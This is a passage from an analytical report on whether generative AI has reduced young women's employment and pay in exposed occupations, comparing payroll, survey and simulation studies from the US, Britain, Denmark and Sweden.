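Compounded over the 43 months to June 2026, the yearly rates imply that employment fell by about 15% for young women in the most exposed jobs and 9% for young men.

If AI were hurting young women more than young men in the same kind of work, young women should trail young men by much more in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Since 2022 the gap has been only 0.6 points a year larger in exposed jobs. In the past year it was larger in the least exposed group, although that group is small and its figures for a single year may be erratic.

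Few of these young women were dismissed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the paper behind the dashboard, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employers had cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs, while young workers had become less likely to leave them. Experienced workers showed no comparable decline, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The results were broadly similar for women and men. A 45-year-old bookkeeper has therefore probably kept her job, but a 23-year-old may struggle to become one.

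### How much the mix of jobs explains

The lab attributes the AI-related differences between young women and men mainly to the jobs they hold. Its figures can be used to check how much of these differences the mix of jobs can explain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups employed 65.0% of young women and 50.5% of young men. Suppose that women and men in the same jobs had seen the same growth:

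Women: (0.650 × −11%) + (0.350 × 10%) = −3.65%

Men: (0.505 × −11%) + (0.495 × 10%) = −0.6%

The mix of jobs alone would have put young women about three points behind young men.

The lab reports that women's employment also grew more slowly than men's within every exposure group. Compounding the yearly rates gives a shortfall of about 6.5 points in the most exposed group and 5.3 points in the least exposed. The lab gives no growth rates by sex for the three groups in between. If the shortfall there was similar, women's employment growth was about 8 to 9.5 points lower than men's in total, and the mix of jobs accounts for roughly a third of that gap.

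Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women* that most of the gap comes from the mix of jobs, which these figures don't support. The lab claimed only that the part of the gap *related to exposure* comes mostly from the mix, which the figures do support. Exposure could account for the three points from the mix and about one more, the difference between 6.5 and 5.3. The remaining five or so points also appear in jobs with little exposure to AI.

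Some of that remainder could arise because men and women hold different jobs within each of the five broad groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the largest occupations for men and for women in each group, for workers of all ages. In the least exposed group, men mostly move freight, drive forklifts and tend gardens, while women clean, pack goods and care for people at home. In the most exposed group, software developers are among the five largest occupations for men, and accountants and human resources specialists are among the five largest for women. The list also shows chief executives as the largest occupation for men in that group. Chief executives are rare, so some job titles were probably matched to the wrong occupations.

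ADP's clients aren't typical employers. The Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, puts 37.8% of young women and 31.4% of young men in the two most exposed groups. The gap is about six points, compared with about 15 in ADP's payroll sample. With the survey's shares, the same calculation would put women only 1.3 points behind men, even if exposed jobs had shrunk as fast nationally as they did among ADP's clients.

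Young workers' employment in exposed jobs probably didn't shrink as fast as it did in the payroll sample. In the American Community Survey, a larger yearly survey, their employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. The difference in the payroll sample was 13.2 points over a comparable period.

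### Pew's comparison across all ages

In Pew's October analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) used the Current Population Survey and a new exposure score, which runs from 0 to 3.5 across 480 occupations. Smith compared average employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026. For each extra point of exposure, men's employment grew by 6.3% and women's by 0.2%.

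These rates compound with each point. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1, gives the scores of some familiar jobs, so Pew's model can be used to estimate growth at those scores.

| Exposure score | A job with that score | Men's modelled growth | Women's modelled growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least exposed occupation | −4.9% | −0.1% |
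| 0.80 | Carpenter | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.64 | Bank teller | +5.1% | +0.2% |
| 3.09 | Accountant or auditor | +14.9% | +0.4% |
| 3.50 | Top of the scale | +17.8% | +0.5% |

The figures come from a fitted line, so they don't show what happened to individual occupations such as bank tellers or accountants. Women's employment did better than men's below a score of about 0.8 and worse above it. If women had held half the jobs in an occupation at the top of the scale in 2017–19, growth at these rates would have cut their share to 46%. Women's employment in the most exposed occupations didn't fall, but it hardly grew, while men's grew a lot.

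The results differ sharply by education.

| Highest education | Men, change per point | Women, change per point |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Neither figure for graduates differs significantly from zero. Among people without a degree, women's employment did worse as exposure rose and men's did better. Adkins (2026) points out in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that few men without degrees work in highly exposed occupations.

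The men's gains may therefore involve few people. If an exposed occupation employed 200,000 women and 20,000 men without degrees, a 9.5% fall in women's employment would remove 19,000 jobs, while an 8.8% rise in men's would add 1,760.

These losses are not visible in women's overall figure of +0.2%. That figure is well above the figures for both groups without degrees, probably because the number of female graduates grew between the two periods and graduates hold many of the most exposed jobs.

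### Why the two results differ

The two analyses are easier to compare on a yearly basis. The midpoints of Pew's two periods, mid-2018 and October 2024, are about six and a quarter years apart.

| | Stanford and ADP | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Aged 22 to 25 | All ages |
| Data | Payroll records | Household survey |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | 2017–19 to 2023–26 |
| Exposure score | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Pew's own scale |
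| Women against men, most exposed jobs | Behind by 2.0 points a year | Behind by about 2.5 points a year |
| Women against men, least exposed jobs | Behind by 1.4 points a year | Ahead by about 0.8 points a year |

The payroll records and the survey roughly agree about the most exposed jobs. In the least exposed jobs, women's employment grew more slowly than men's in the payroll records but faster in the survey. This disagreement matters because women's slower growth in exposed jobs is evidence of an AI effect only if women did better in less exposed jobs.

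Part of the disagreement may come from the lab's payroll sample, which includes only firms with five years of ADP records and so misses jobs at new businesses. *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men* (Arshad, 2026) reports that women account for nearly all recent American job growth, as men leave the labour force. That fits Pew's findings on unexposed jobs better than the lab's, though Arshad's figure covers all ages.

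The payroll records and the American Community Survey give very similar results for young workers in professional, information and financial services, but not in education, health and public administration. In that sector, the survey shows employment growing 24.5 points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group, while the payroll records show it growing 7.4 points less. Women hold about three quarters of American healthcare jobs, so the payroll sample may miss growth in exposed work that many young women do. However, the Census Bureau changed the survey's population weights in 2024, and the survey's figure is 13 points lower without weights.

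Workers aged 22 to 25 were only 7.4% of the payroll sample in November 2022, so a 15% fall in their employment would lower total employment by about 1%. Pew's results therefore mostly describe women over 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little relationship between exposure and employment among older workers since 2022, so it is harder to attribute the widening gap in Pew's results to anything that has happened since ChatGPT's release.

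The baseline years are a more likely reason. About 70% of the time between the midpoints of Pew's two periods had passed before ChatGPT existed. Pew's estimate also includes changes in women's and men's jobs during the pandemic, when shops and restaurants closed and office hiring boomed. Men could have gained most of their lead in exposed jobs before any employer had a chatbot, and Smith's two averages can't show when they gained it.

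In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then returned to about its earlier relative level by November 2022. Using either 2018–19 or November 2022 as the baseline would therefore give a similar result for young workers. This is only a partial check on the baseline because it combines women and men and leaves out older workers.

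The exposure scores also rank women's jobs differently. Bank tellers are near the middle of Pew's scale, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count tellers, office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists among the relatively exposed jobs. If clerical jobs are losing workers and most of those jobs score between 1.5 and 2.5 on Pew's scale, employment would dip in the middle of the scale, which a model with a single growth rate per point can't show. This difference in ranking is expected, because raters disagree most about how to rank desk jobs.

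The two sources largely agree on education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure made little difference to employment in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees. Where fewer than 30% do, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and this pattern extended to workers aged up to 30. They suggest that experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. The losses in Pew's data are also concentrated among women without degrees, many of them in clerical and customer service work. This is the best evidence that some women have lost employment in exposed jobs, though it doesn't establish that AI is the reason.

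### What had changed before ChatGPT

Young workers' prospects in exposed jobs began to worsen before ChatGPT. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group in each state would be claiming unemployment benefits. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, partly because the unexposed ones include construction, which has seasonal layoffs. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after the release.

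Office and administrative support, where most workers are women, was among the groups whose risk rose sharply. Frank and colleagues then accounted for how exposed jobs might respond to interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022. The period after ChatGPT's release had a large relationship with exposure before this adjustment, but no significant separate relationship once it was made.

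However, most of the decline in the payroll data is in hiring, which benefit claims measure poorly because a graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim. So Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. This difference appeared before late 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs were on a different path before ChatGPT. They argue that a correction after the pandemic boom should have ended in late 2022, when those jobs were back to their old position. Instead, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell another 17 or 18 points relative to the least exposed, and kept falling after interest rates stabilised and then came down. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed their estimate from −17.9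 points to −17.8.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation had a much larger effect, cutting the estimate to −9.1. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two possible explanations. Young graduates may have fared badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be best at the knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

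The timing of the decline does not settle whether AI caused it. Richardson reports in *Employment in AI-exposed occupations contracted in June* that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs has been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2023. But the Stanford lab acknowledges that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab attributes the earlier fall mainly to causes other than AI.

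In the US Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used government records of hiring by industry and found that hiring of young people in exposed industries dropped suddenly when ChatGPT appeared. The same records show earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. An immediate drop is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, which few employers had adopted by then, unless they were already hiring less in anticipation of AI.

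If AI contributed to the decline among young workers, it probably did so mainly from 2024 onward. Pew's comparison averages 2023 with the years after it, so it is poorly suited to detecting such a late effect.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs that AI could help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work across American occupations. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and janitors and electricians are near the bottom. Remote work could reduce hiring of beginners even without AI, because it makes new staff harder to supervise and slows their learning from colleagues.

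Lambert and Schindler estimated how AI exposure and remote-work exposure affected junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they estimated each effect separately, occupations two standard deviations higher in either kind of exposure had a junior share of hires about five percentage points lower by 2025. When they put both in the same model, the remote-work effect stayed about the same and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a size they couldn't distinguish from zero.

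They also matched firms whose mix of occupations made them equally likely to adopt remote work, then compared those that had advertised remote or hybrid posts in 2021–22 with those that hadn't. The firms that had advertised such posts later hired a smaller share of juniors. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of exposure scores because it is based on actual adoption of remote work, but it covers only the balance between junior and senior hires, and only up to 2025.

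*Nine Raters, One Index*, a British study by Henseke and colleagues, gives similar support. It uses monthly counts of online job adverts by occupation and local area up to June 2026. Under all nine language models' exposure ratings, adverts for more exposed occupations fell relative to others after 2022, continuing an earlier trend. The researchers then let occupations in which many people work from home follow their own path over time. Exposure was then associated with more adverts under seven of the nine raters and slightly fewer under the other two, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero. The results therefore don't support the idea that AI has reduced demand for exposed occupations in Britain.

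Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree with Lambert and Schindler about the United States. Their estimate for young workers shrank only from −17.9 to −15.2 points when they adjusted for the share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job adverts.

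Their most useful evidence for women comes from jobs that people can't easily do from home. Among these, too, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, which include bank teller, office clerk, bookkeeping clerk and receptionist. Remote work therefore seems less able to explain young women's losses in clerical jobs than young men's losses in software.

Remote work and AI may also have combined to cause the decline. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work split junior jobs into separate, routine computer tasks, which made them easier for AI to take over. If so, a model that attributes the whole decline to either one will be partly wrong.

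### Fewer openings for everyone

Young people also depend more than others on new jobs, and employers have been creating fewer. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains that American firms have mostly kept their staff and hired little since 2023, which protects people in work but shuts out newcomers.

St. Louis Fed economists tried to separate the effects of this slowdown and of AI on unemployment among people aged 18 to 24. Between April 2023 and late 2025, a general scarcity of jobs raised their unemployment rate by 2.9 percentage points, while employers' growing preference for workers with AI skills raised it by 1.1 points, according to Fast Company Middle East. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* concludes that AI isn't eliminating jobs across the economy but is making it harder for young people to get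 a first job.

The 1.1 points come from demand for people who can use AI. They may leave out jobs that disappear because AI does the work, so they could understate AI's part.

A general slowdown would affect jobs at every level of exposure, which fits well with the payroll finding that young women trailed young men at every level. But it doesn't explain why women would be affected more than men, nor does it easily explain why young people's employment fell in exposed jobs and grew in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar split by exposure among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. This counts against the idea that employment fell more in exposed jobs because people tend to enter them after university, at the age when they most need someone to hire them.

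Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about ten points less for each additional standard deviation of handing over whole tasks. Working alongside AI had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. AI explains this difference better than a general slowdown does, because neither interest rates nor a shortage of openings would obviously produce it.

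### A comparison that could separate the causes

Exposure scores can't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work or interest rates, because the same desk jobs are sensitive to more than one of them. A better design would compare employers that have adopted AI with similar ones that haven't, following women and men in the same occupation at both. The following figures are invented, with employment of young clerks set to 100 before adoption.

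| Young clerks after two years | Firms that adopted AI | Similar firms that didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 86 | 93 | −7 |
| Men | 90 | 97 | −7 |

AI reduced employment by seven points for both women and men. In the adopting firms, women's employment fell by 14% and men's by 10%, but women also did worse than men by four points in the other firms, so that gap has some other cause. If the last column had shown −10 for women and −7 for men, AI would have reduced women's employment more than men's within the same job.

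The firms would also need similar remote-work policies. Lambert and Schindler's method could match firms this way if researchers recorded when each firm adopted AI and when it let staff work from home. The researchers would also need each worker's sex, age, education and detailed occupation, since Pew found opposite trends for women and men without degrees.

Denmark comes closest to having such data, because researchers there can link surveys about AI use to official employment records. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that compared changes over time between AI adopters and non-adopters, and concluded that AI adoption wasn't the main cause of the fall in young people's employment. Making this comparison separately for women and men would directly test whether AI has affected them differently.

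Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that even this design has weaknesses. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing or shrinking anyway, so the comparison works only if the two groups followed similar paths beforehand. Some firms may stop hiring because they expect to use AI later. An adopter might also win customers from its rivals, whose staff numbers would then fall because of AI even though they don't use it.

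The Stanford researchers can't run this test themselves because ADP hides the identity of its clients. They instead compared states and found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the most Claude use relative to the workforce. But those states may also have more remote work.

The existing data would allow a simpler check. Receptionists and office clerks are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while marriage therapists and mental health social workers can work from home but are relatively unexposed. Women hold most of the jobs in both groups. If young women's employment has fallen among receptionists and clerks but not among therapists and social workers, remote work is probably not the cause. The answer would still be uncertain, because demand for mental health care may be rising for unrelated reasons.

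## Whether exposure has changed women's pay

Most women in exposed jobs have kept those jobs, so AI may have affected these women mainly through their pay. Studies comparing pay in exposed and less exposed jobs in Britain, Denmark and the United States have found mostly small changes, and few report them separately for women and men.

### Why pay could rise or fall

Suppose AI lets a payroll clerk process 400 payslips a day instead of 300. Each hour of the clerk's work is now worth more, and pay should rise if employers compete for these clerks. But the firm may also need fewer clerks, and it won't pay a person much more than software costs for the same work. The job may also become easier to enter. If a chatbot can explain the tax rules, people who never learned them can apply, and clerks who spent years learning them lose some bargaining power.

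Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) models AI as a cheap supply of knowledge that people would otherwise learn at school, and in that model average pay in an exposed job can rise or fall.

Pay can also move in opposite directions within one occupation. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated how good American workers are at different kinds of task, then simulated language models taking over information processing. In the simulation, office workers who were best at processing information moved to other jobs and lost pay, while those who were better at dealing with customers and coordinating work stayed and earned more. The biggest gains went to people who moved into office jobs once those jobs no longer required skills they lacked. Average pay in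 the most exposed occupations rose, largely because different people held the jobs, so the average could rise even when some of the original clerks lost pay.

This is a projection, and it leaves out any fall in the price of office work caused by AI. But it suggests how women could lose more than men in the same job. If female secretaries generally type more and negotiate less than male ones, as in Bizopoulou's small sample, they are more likely to be the specialists who lose.

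### Pay in exposed jobs so far

Exposed jobs pay more than others on average, but AI is probably not the reason. Rai found that, with both the AIOE and GPT-4's task ratings, the link between exposure and pay turned from positive to negative after accounting for how much cognitive ability each job needs. Accounting for how routine the job is made little difference. With Webb's patent scores, the link was modest and didn't reverse.

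The negative link is weaker evidence than it may seem. The AIOE has a correlation of 0.85 with cognitive ability, so adjusting for cognitive ability leaves only about 28% of the AIOE's variation to compare with pay. It is safer to conclude that well-paid jobs tend to need cognitive skills, which also raise their exposure scores. Rai found that a much-cited divergence in pay before ChatGPT almost disappeared after the same adjustment.

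Studies of changes in pay avoid part of this problem, because they compare each occupation with its own past. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke and colleagues used pay data on 279,709 British employees from 2017 to early 2026 to compare pay in occupations with high and low exposure, at roughly the 81st and 29th percentiles. The high-exposure occupation's pay advantage was 0.020 log points smaller after 2022, or about 2%, and it shrank under all nine language models' ratings. The year-by-year estimates of when it shrank use one model's ratings.

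| Year | Pay advantage of exposed jobs compared with 2022 (approximate percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | +3.1 |
| 2018 | +3.3 |
| 2019 | +2.3 |
| 2020 | +2.2 |
| 2021 | −0.1 |
| 2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | +0.3 |
| 2024 | −1.7 |
| 2025 | −3.7 |
| Early 2026 | −4.6 |

The advantage had already shrunk by about three points before ChatGPT existed, so something other than generative AI was narrowing it. It then held steady until 2024, when it began to fall again. The researchers think this timing fits the gradual spread of AI better than ChatGPT's release date, but they don't claim that AI caused the fall. Whatever narrowed the advantage before 2021 may have resumed.

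American studies differ on whether exposure has raised or lowered pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in occupations more exposed to language models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, using survey data up to June 2026, found losses among graduates. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations on the AIOE, including software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, including truck drivers and waiters. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling raised pay by about 7.5% in the most exposed jobs and 1.7% in the least exposed. Afterwards, the figure fell to about 6.9% in the most exposed jobs and stayed the same in the least exposed. A graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed job earned about 3% less than the comparison with the least exposed jobs would predict.

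The difference in the value of schooling between the two groups was stable before ChatGPT, and a placebo test that dated the change to January 2020 showed no effect. This makes the evidence on timing more persuasive than the British evidence. But the study still compares lawyers with waiters, so Rai's objection applies. Anything that reduced the value of education in office work after 2022 could produce the same result.

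The study also found that early experience had become more valuable in exposed jobs, while each extra year late in a career had become less valuable. This is hard to apply to women, because the survey doesn't record time out of work and the researchers counted years since leaving school as experience. A woman who stopped working for ten years to raise children therefore appears to have ten more years of experience than she does.

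### Danish workers who use AI

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, because researchers there know who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, teachers, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

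Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. These differences existed before ChatGPT and didn't grow after its release. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2% in either direction. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain in earnings. Among users, 97.7% said AI hadn't affected their earnings.

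Modest benefits may explain some of this. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved at 3%. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, the later study would probably have detected it, but it could have missed a rise of 1%. Also, 85% of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, which may have given employers little reason to pay more for it.

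The comparison between users and non-users would miss a fall in pay that affected both groups, which could happen if AI made a whole occupation easier to enter. Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of this, since the 11 occupations together kept a stable share of about 20% of Danish earnings and hours. However, a rise in software developers' pay could have offset a fall in clerks'. The Danish records also end in 2024, just as British pay in exposed jobs began to fall again. The British change that year was small enough to fit within the Danish margin of error.

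Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of AI users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employed Danes. The most common moves were into IT support and, less clearly, office clerk jobs. The gains fit Freund and Mann's prediction that newcomers would benefit, but people often change occupation because the new job pays more, with or without AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard's main results combine women and men, but they put a rough limit on how much pay women have lost by using AI less. If using ChatGPT raised pay by the full 2%, the 16-point gap in use found in the earlier Danish research would have lowered women's average pay by only about 0.3% relative to men's.

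### What this means for the gender pay gap

The British, American and Danish studies include workers' sex only as a control. This adjusts for the average difference in pay between women and men, but it can't show whether women's pay in exposed jobs changed differently from men's. Seo and Chung similarly complain that the wider debate mostly ignores gender or treats it as a matter of occupational exposure. None of these studies estimates how AI has changed the gender pay gap, so claims about a link rely on simulations and on which jobs women and men hold.

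*Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality* (Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed simulation, which covers Sweden and uses wage records from 2021 and the language-model version of the AIOE. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's average exposure was 0.548 and men's was 0.448. Women earned 8.7% less than men overall and 15.4% less than men with equal exposure. The second gap is larger because women held more of the exposed jobs, which paid better. Given Rai's results, the better pay probably reflects the skills those jobs need more than any effect of AI.

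They then assumed that AI would change pay in the most exposed job by 3% a year for five years, or 15.9% in total, and by proportionally less in other jobs. They used the IMF's complementarity score to decide whether pay in each job would rise or fall.

| Jobs that lose pay | Change in the size of the Swedish gender pay gap |
|---|---|
| None, so every job gains | 17% smaller |
| The tenth with the lowest complementarity | 2% smaller |
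| The half with the lowest complementarity | 7% larger |
| All | 20% larger |

In the last row, women's pay falls by about 8.7% and men's by 7.1% at those average exposures, which widens the pay gap from 8.7% to roughly 10.4%. Gardberg and colleagues conclude that even modest losses in a small share of jobs would widen the gap, but in their baseline it still narrows slightly when a tenth of jobs lose pay. They describe the simulation as mechanical. It keeps everyone in their 2021 job, and the 3% is an assumption.

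The result also depends on the exposure index. On the British index, women and men are equally exposed on average, so if pay fell in proportion to exposure, women's and men's average pay would fall by the same percentage and the pay gap wouldn't change.

A smaller example shows what a pay cut in clerical jobs alone would do. American women earned 85% of men's median hourly pay in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Gender pay gap in U.S. has narrowed slightly over 2 decades*. Suppose that men average $40 an hour and women $34, the same ratio, and that clerks earn $25 and managers and computing staff earn $60, whatever their sex. In line with the employment figures used earlier, clerical jobs employ 16% of women and 5% of men, and management and computing jobs about 13% of women and 19% of men.

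| Change in pay | Women's average | Men's average | Gender pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $34.00 | $40.00 | 15.0% |
| Clerks lose 2% | $33.92 | $39.98 | 15.1% |
| Clerks lose 10% | $33.60 | $39.88 | 15.7% |
| Managers and computing staff lose 2% | $33.84 | $39.77 | 14.9% |
| Both groups lose 2% | $33.76 | $39.75 | 15.1% |

A 2% cut in clerical pay costs a full-time clerk about $1,000 a year, but it widens the overall gender pay gap by only about 0.15 percentage points. Most women aren't clerks, and clerks earn less than average, so their losses have little effect on women's average pay. Clerical pay would have to fall by more than 13% to widen the gap by one point. Fortune (2026) reported from Census Bureau figures that the American gap had widened for two years in a row by March 2026, as men's earnings grew faster than women's. On these numbers, lower clerical pay is unlikely to explain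 much of that widening.

If pay also falls in highly paid exposed jobs, men's losses would offset some of women's, and the gender pay gap would hardly change. Levy Yeyati and colleagues provide some evidence for this, as they found the largest losses among highly educated workers. But low-paid women could still end up worse off. Cerquitelli found that exposure among male-dominated occupations is concentrated in the better-paid ones, so pay cuts that followed exposure would affect more low-paid women than low-paid men.

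The example also assumes that everyone keeps working. Pay gaps usually cover only people with jobs, and IMF researchers found that the lowest-paid women in jobs at risk of substitution were the most likely to stop working or looking for work. If one in ten clerks of each sex left paid work and nobody's pay changed, women's average would rise to $34.15 and men's to $40.08. The gap would narrow from 15.0% to 14.8% because some of the lowest-paid women would no longer be included.
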